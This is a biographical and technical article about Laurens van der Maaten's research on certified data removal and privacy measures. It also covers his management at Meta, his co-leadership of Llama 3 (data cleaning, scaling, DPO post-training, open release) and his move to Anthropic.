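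Their procedure begins with a Newton update:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

Here w* stands for the trained parameters, Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope of the loss at w*, and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. For example, if the model is a single number fitted to 2, 4 and 9 by least squares, the best fit is their mean, 5. At 5, the slope from the 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature from the other two records is 2 + 2 = 4. The update to delete the 9 gives 5 − 8/4 = 3, which is the mean of 2 and 4.

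The answer is exact because squared error is a parabola, and one Newton step reaches its minimum. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, the loss is only approximately a parabola near the solution, so the update is slightly off. The direction of that error could reveal something about the deleted record.

Guo and colleagues hide this error by adding a random linear term to the loss before training. Anyone who examines the model after a removal finds that it is not quite at the minimum for the remaining data, but can't tell how much of the discrepancy comes from the random term and how much from the deleted record. Each removal uses up part of a fixed error budget, and when the budget runs out, the owner has to retrain the model.

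They tested the method on four classification tasks:

| Task | What the removal applied to | Removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | Whole linear model | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Photographs of scenes | Last layer | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Film reviews | Last layer | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers | Last layer, on private features | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

The noise lowered accuracy on the scene photographs from 88.6% to 83.3% in a model that could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining. That model used ε = 1, which allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of up to 2.7 and is a much weaker guarantee than ε = 0.1. Unusual records were harder to remove than typical ones. Among the digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the largest updates, presumably because the model depended on their individual details.

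The guarantee covers only linear models with a convex loss. It can apply to the last layer of a neural network if the earlier layers were trained on data that nobody will ask to withdraw, or were trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect them. The house-number test used differentially private training. For the scene photographs, the earlier layers came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images in van der Maaten's hashtag project. Guo and colleagues treated those images as public, so the method does not help a user who wants one of them deleted.

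The proof does not cover large language models because their loss is not convex. In 2026, the dependable ways to guarantee a deletion from one still seem to be retraining it or having trained it with differential privacy from the start. Two papers from 2025 extend the idea. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* allows the guarantee to fail on a small fraction of datasets, and *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* uses local updates to approximate the predictions of a retrained deep network.

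### Differential privacy

The ratio in the definition comes from differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record changes the probabilities of a computation's outputs only slightly. A model trained this way never needs a removal procedure, because it would have been much the same without any given record. But a model can allow perfect removal without being differentially private, as with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by finding the most similar stored example. Its owner can remove a record by deleting it from the store.

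Guo and colleagues preferred removal because differential privacy usually makes a model much less accurate. In the house-number experiment, at ε of about 0.1, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy. A private network whose last layer was trained separately and supported removal reached 71.2%.

Van der Maaten also objected that the guarantee only limits what an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data. An attacker who asks that about a particular record must already have it. This is a serious threat for a register of cancer patients, since being in the register is itself the secret. But if a company trains on the photographs of all its users, everybody knows whose photographs are in the data, and the users care about what the pictures show. *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information* (Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten, 2021) called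 this a mismatch, because real attacks can use whatever a model reveals, whether or not they concern membership.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it assumes a well-informed attacker only as a worst case. If the guarantee holds against someone who knows the record and everything else in the dataset, it also holds against someone who knows less. It also covers every individual, and Hannun and colleagues themselves credit it with avoiding the "just a few" failure, in which a method protects most people and exposes a handful. The objection therefore points to practical drawbacks rather than a lack of safety. People may give up accuracy for protection they don't need, and ε is hard to translate into what they want to know, which is how much of their data someone could recover.

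### Fisher information loss

Hannun and colleagues answered that question with Fisher information, a classical statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Here the observation is the released model and the unknown quantity is the training data. If a slight change in a patient's age would noticeably change how likely training is to produce each possible model, the released model contains a lot of information about that age.

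With several unknown values, Fisher information is a matrix. A model has a Fisher information loss of η if the matrix's largest singular value, which measures the direction in which most information leaks, is at most η². The Cramér-Rao bound, a theorem from the 1940s, then limits every unbiased estimate ẑ of a value in the data:

Var(ẑ) ≥ 1/η²

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average to zero. Suppose someone publishes a single value after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2. The Fisher information is 1/2² = 0.25, so η is 0.5 and any unbiased reconstruction has a variance of at least 4. The attacker can do no better than to use the published number as the estimate. If the owner publishes four such versions, each with fresh noise, η doubles to 1 and the minimum variance drops to 1, which the attacker achieves by averaging them.

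If a trained model's parameters have added noise with standard deviation σ, η is the sensitivity of the parameters to the data, divided by σ. For example, if changing a value by 1 moves the parameters by at most 0.1, and σ is 2, then η is 0.05 and the minimum variance is 400. Hannun and colleagues calculated η for linear and logistic regression, where the sensitivity has an exact formula.

Unlike ε, η can be different for each person in the data. In a model that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the images that leaked least were very typical 1s, and those that leaked most were idiosyncratic, much like the digits that were hard to remove. To even this out, Hannun and colleagues repeatedly retrained the model with less weight on the examples that leaked most. After a few rounds every example had the same η, with little effect on accuracy. This did not always reduce the average η. In the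 linear model for digits, it rose from 0.040 to 0.047, so some people's protection got worse.

They also checked the measure against actual attacks. An attacker tried to use a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin to infer which of three variants of a gene a patient had. The attacker knew everything else in the training data. The attack became less accurate as η fell. With an average η of about 0.001, it no longer worked well, and the dose predictions were hardly worse. The paper won the best paper award at UAI 2021, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence, as van der Maaten notes on his CV.

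The weak point of Fisher information loss is its assumption that the attacker's estimate is unbiased, which rules out using outside knowledge. An attacker who knows that most patients in a clinic are about 70 can guess 70 for all of them. This guess has no variance and will often be close. Hannun and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption may fail when the attacker has other information. Differential privacy does not need this assumption, which is a strong advantage because real attackers usually know something. Fisher information loss does allow for a well-informed attacker in one respect, since its measure of one record's leakage assumes that the attacker knows all the other records.

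Guo, van der Maaten and two colleagues brought the two approaches closer together in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022). The paper uses the Cramér-Rao bound and the more general Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound to limit how accurately training data can be reconstructed from privately trained models.

### The confidentiality paper of 2024

The later paper *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (Chaudhuri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is also based on the more general bound, but it addresses a different leak. Instead of sending a whole photograph to a company's model, a phone could process it part of the way and send only the resulting features, with some noise added. The paper examines how well someone who sees those noisy features could reconstruct the photograph. Van der Maaten was one of its five authors, as was Mark Tygert,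 who is thanked in the Fisher information paper for essential contributions to its ideas.

The Cramér-Rao bound considers only infinitesimal changes to the input and requires a smooth model. The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound allows changes of any size. If changing one input value by h moves the features by a distance z, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then any unbiased estimate of that value has

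variance ≥ h² / (exp(z²/σ²) − 1)

The guarantee is strong when two clearly different pictures have nearly the same features, because the noise then makes it hard to tell which one the phone sent. With h = 0.5, z = 0.1 and σ = 1, the variance is at least 24.9. As h shrinks towards zero, the formula becomes the Cramér-Rao bound. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for large changes to the picture that barely alter its features. Every change it finds gives a valid bound, so the search doesn't have to be perfect.

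The results were disappointing. On handwritten digits, noise that lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 95.1% gave a sizeable bound, but the bound offered little protection because an attacker could remove most of the uncertainty by rounding every pixel to black or white. On CIFAR-10, the guarantees came close to ruling out decent reconstructions, but accuracy fell from 70% to 50%, even though Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy in their experiments as small.

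On ImageNet, they called the bounds for a ResNet "useless for all practical purposes". The bounds for Swin-T, a newer type of network, were no better, even though the noise lowered its accuracy from 64% to 54%. The bounds did not rule out reconstructions that a person could not tell from the original pictures, but this does not prove that an attacker could produce them.

One likely reason is that the ResNet turned 24,843 input values into 25,088 features, which left room to encode the whole picture. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that sending fewer features, with noise as a supplement, would be more effective.

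## Research director, Llama 3 and the move to Anthropic

While he was publishing on privacy, van der Maaten also moved into management. He had joined in 2015 as a research scientist, and by August 2023, when he appeared on the Super Data Science Podcast, he was a senior research director at Meta AI. It is unclear when he first became a director. In March 2025 he described himself on his home page as a distinguished research scientist, a title usually given to very senior staff who do technical work rather than manage people.

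It is also unclear whether he ever held a post in GenAI, Meta's generative AI group. Heise online's *Meta on a shopping spree* (2025) reports that GenAI was responsible for Llama while FAIR did basic research, so his work on Llama probably put him in GenAI or close to it. But neither his CV nor an older biography copied by AMiner, a database of researchers, mentions a post there. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Meta moved Llama into a new unit called AGI Foundations and kept FAIR separate. His biographies don't mention that unit either.

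### The team of more than 130 researchers

On his CV, van der Maaten says that before Llama 3 he led more than 130 researchers working on "grand challenges in the natural sciences". He credits the team with Cicero, ESM-2 and ESMFold, OC22, and the first Llama. Cicero plays a board game and Llama is a general language model, so the team's work evidently went beyond the natural sciences.

Cicero plays Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises are not binding, so players must work out what the others want and whether they are lying. Cicero used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, chose a plan, and wrote messages that fitted it. Van der Maaten told the Super Data Science Podcast that it was pretty much the first system to combine the planning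 methods of game-playing AI with natural-language communication. He called it competitive with the top players in the world. The host made the more modest claim that it ranked at the 90th percentile.

ESM-2 is a language model for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are about 20 kinds, so a program can read it like text in a 20-letter alphabet. The team trained the model on databases of hundreds of millions of sequences, hiding some of the amino acids and having the model predict them. Two amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch when the protein folds, and a mutation in one then often occurs with a matching mutation in the other. Learning these pairs improves the model's predictions and gives it some information about the folded shape. ESMFold uses this information to predict the shape, which determines what the protein does and is expensive to measure.

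AlphaFold 2, the best-known program for this task, relies on a comparison with related proteins. ESMFold does not, which helps in designing proteins unlike any in nature, because they may have no relatives. Even a chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. ESMFold was much faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate on average, so Van der Maaten was generous in saying that it matched AlphaFold 2's quality. He mentioned possible uses ranging from drug discovery to enzymes that compost plastic. The team had no particular protein in mind, and he also saw the project as a way to gain experience with language models.

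Larry Zitnick started the Open Catalyst project to find better catalysts for storing renewable energy as hydrogen. Chemists can simulate a catalyst with density functional theory, which calculates how electrons behave, but one reaction can take days. Even at one day each, a million candidates would take a single computer about 2,700 years. The team ran the simulation on a sample of catalysts and used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat atoms as points and pass information between neighbours. A trained network can quickly estimate the outcome for a new catalyst, so chemists can run the full simulation on only the most promising ones. OC22, the project's 2022 dataset, covers catalysts made from metal oxides.

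The first Llama came out in February 2023, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields. The American Bazaar reported that Meta trained it on publicly available data and made it efficient enough for researchers to run on a single graphics chip. TechRepublic's *Will Meta's Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?* reported that the paper had 14 authors, most of whom had left Meta by May 2025. The authors included Armand Joulin, who had trained networks on Flickr captions with van der Maaten in 2015, but not van der Maaten himself.

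The papers on the other three projects are also missing from the *Publications* list on van der Maaten's website. His own papers from 2020 to 2022 are mostly about privacy, image recognition and physical reasoning. He said in the interview that he was not very deeply involved in the technical work on Cicero. He described his role in Open Catalyst as supporting it, and when ESM came up, he suggested that the host invite Alex Rives from the team. He led the organisation where these projects happened, but the scientific credit belongs mainly to the people who wrote the papers.

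### A director's job and high-risk research

Van der Maaten told the Super Data Science Podcast that his job as a director was to create an environment in which teams could succeed, by getting them the resources they needed and encouraging them to take bigger risks. His teams were spread across the United States and Europe, and he thought time zones were the one problem with remote work that nobody could fix. Living in New York helped, because he could work with Europe in the morning and the West Coast later in the day.

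He had avoided most management books because they promise that an organisation will run well if you do four particular things. The one he recommended was *Reframing Organizations* by Bolman and Deal, which had taught him to look at an organisation in several ways. He also travelled to Africa every year to teach introductory computer vision in a master's programme founded by Moustapha Cissé, a co-author of his first paper on adversarial images.

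He liked to ask people "what if you succeed?" about their projects. If they had no good answer, he thought they were working on the wrong thing, because a project's impact can't exceed its best case. He looked for subjects that few others were studying, such as AI for chemistry, and said he would rather fail miserably than not try.

The question leaves out the odds. If one project has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 and another has a 90% chance of a result worth 5, the risky one is worth more on average, 10 against 4.5. A director with 30 independent projects like the risky one has a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, while a doctoral student with only one will probably end up with no result. Van der Maaten acknowledged that how much risk to take is a personal choice. He also warned people not to trust anyone's career advice, including his own, because the field had changed so much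 since he entered it.

He argued that risky research becomes useful to the company "more often than not". His example was Open Catalyst, whose methods turned out to help with choosing materials for Meta's headsets. That is a good example of an unplanned benefit, but all the projects he discussed in the interview had gone well, so they provide little evidence of how often risky research fails.

### Technical co-lead of Llama 3

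Van der Maaten describes himself on his CV as technical co-lead of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, lists him among more than 230 core contributors, who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration. The names are in alphabetical order with no roles, so the list does not show which decisions were his. Four of his seven co-authors on the hashtag paper are also among the contributors.

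The largest model has 405 billion parameters. The team pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost 50 times as much computation as Meta used for the largest Llama 2 model. The team also trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for much longer than would be efficient if training were the only cost. A small model trained for longer gives better answers at the same running cost.

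The team deliberately kept the design simple. They chose a dense transformer, which uses every parameter to process each token, over a mixture of experts, which uses only some, because the dense version was more stable to train. Most of the improvement over Llama 2 came from scale and better data. About half of the tokens were general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The team chose these proportions by training small models on different mixtures and using the results to predict how a large model would perform.

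Much of the work was cleaning the training data. The team deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents, which removed menus and cookie warnings but also some good text. It also used Llama 2 to label whether web pages met the team's quality requirements, then trained smaller, faster models on those labels. This is similar to learning from hashtags, since the labels took little human effort and some must have been wrong.

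The Llama team compared the finished model with its main competitors of July 2024. The tests in this table cover general knowledge (MMLU), programming (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
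| GPQA | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

On all four tests, Llama 3 beat the version of GPT-4 it was compared with and came close to GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly ahead on science questions.

Such scores mean little if the test questions were in the training data. To reduce this risk, Meta put a separate team in charge of the pre-training data, with strong incentives to keep test material out. Only a small group of researchers who did not work on the model could run or see the human evaluations. The Llama team called these organisational decisions "pivotal". Van der Maaten, a technical lead with management experience, may well have helped make them, although the paper does not link him to them.

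The team began its safety work by filtering out websites likely to contain personal data or harmful material. It added further safety measures in post-training and released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks users' prompts and Llama's responses.

### Post-training

A pre-trained language model has learned a great deal, but it works by predicting the next token, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Post-training also gave Llama 3 new abilities, such as using tools, and made it better at coding and reasoning.

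The Llama team post-trained the model in several rounds. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and the program keeps only the best. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to produce good example answers. The last method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers of which one is better. For a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is

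L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))])

Here π is the model's current probability of giving a particular answer, π₀ is that probability before this stage, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model's changes count. At first π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

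The older approach trains a model to score answers, then uses reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called PPO, to raise the scores. According to *LLMs4All*, Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better. This fits the preference for simple methods in the rest of the project.

Llama 3's successor, Llama 4, was poorly received in 2025. Van der Maaten's AMiner biography mentions work on "the next generation" of Llama models, but it is undated, and the phrase could refer to either version. There is no good basis for crediting or blaming him for Llama 4.

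### The case for open release

Meta let anyone download Llama 3's weights under its licence. Van der Maaten had defended this policy in 2023 on the Super Data Science Podcast, when the host asked about ethical problems in machine learning. He said Meta released models like Llama 2 so that people outside the company could test them, find problems and help solve them. The Llama team gave much the same reason in 2024, and added that its safety analyses had produced good results.

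The main counter-argument is that nobody can undo a release. If an outsider finds a dangerous flaw in a model that runs only on a company's servers, the company can fix it for every user. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can publish a better version but can't withdraw the old one, so attackers can still exploit the flaw. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, or run it without Llama Guard.

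Outsiders can sometimes find problems without the weights. In his own study of household objects, van der Maaten and his co-authors found failures in five commercial systems whose weights they could not access. But they could not repair those systems, and much research into how a model works internally requires the weights. His argument is convincing for ordinary failures, where more testers mean more fixes, but weaker for abilities that a few people could use to do serious harm, because a fix made after release may come too late.

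### Modular systems and models that think together

At the end of the interview, the host asked what AI could achieve in the coming decades and how it might benefit people. Van der Maaten said he didn't think about it much because such questions were too hard to answer. He said progress felt exponential but might be following a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can't be told apart from an exponential early on but later levels off.

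He was more definite about engineering. One of his favourite papers of 2023 was VisProg, from the Allen Institute, in which a language model reads a description of a task and assembles a program from existing vision tools. To count the people wearing hats in a photograph, for example, the program might find each person, check for a hat and add up the results. Van der Maaten thought complex AI systems would have to be modular, like other software, because developers could not keep training everything as one piece. He had worked on a related idea in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, a 2017 paper with Justin Johnson, Zitnick and others. Llama 3's experimental image system was also modular, since the team attached an image network to the language model without changing the language model's parameters.

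Van der Maaten gave a keynote titled *The Llama Herd of Models* at the CVPR conference on 14 June 2025. In the abstract, he compared early foundation models to what psychologists call System 1, which is fast and intuitive thinking. He wrote that newer models were beginning to reason through a problem before answering, as in the slow and deliberate thinking of System 2. He argued that the next frontier was a "System 3" that would let models think together.

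The abstract doesn't explain how this would work, but simple voting shows why it might help. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, that falls to 70%. Models that learned from mostly the same web pages probably share many mistakes, so the benefit would depend on how different the models are, or on whether they can correct one another by discussing the problem.

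Neither his answer about the future nor the abstract contains a position on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate it. When the host asked in 2023 about the big ethical issues, van der Maaten agreed that privacy and robustness were among them.

### The move to Anthropic

By late 2025, van der Maaten's CV listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, working on Claude post-training. His home page still listed Meta as his employer in March 2025, and he probably still worked there when he gave the keynote on Llama in June. An automatically generated list, Keenable's *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026), dates the move to August 2025 and credits Business Insider. August fits the other dates, but the list carries a warning that it may contain errors, so it is safest to say only that he moved between March and late 2025.

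His move from Meta to Anthropic was uncommon. Of the 20 moves between AI companies that Keenable lists from January 2025 to August 2026, ten were into Meta and only two were from Meta to Anthropic. The move also took him from a company that released its models' weights to one that keeps Claude's private, which fits poorly with his 2023 argument for open release. But his CV gives no reason for the move, and people change employers for many reasons, so it does not show by itself that he changed his mind.

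He has continued to publish on his older interests. The 2025 papers in his *Publications* include NOMAD Projection, a method for mapping large datasets, and a paper with Guo on fingerprinting language models, which helps owners recognise their own models. A third, *Law of the Weakest Link*, is about tasks that require a language model to combine several abilities.

Van der Maaten's profile on Meta AI's website still listed him as a research scientist in New York in May 2026. That was his title in 2015, so the profile was out of date even before he left. No later change of post seems to have been reported by December 2026. His title at Anthropic, "member of technical staff", is common there and indicates little about seniority. His CV does not specify which part of Claude's post-training he works on or whether he leads a team.
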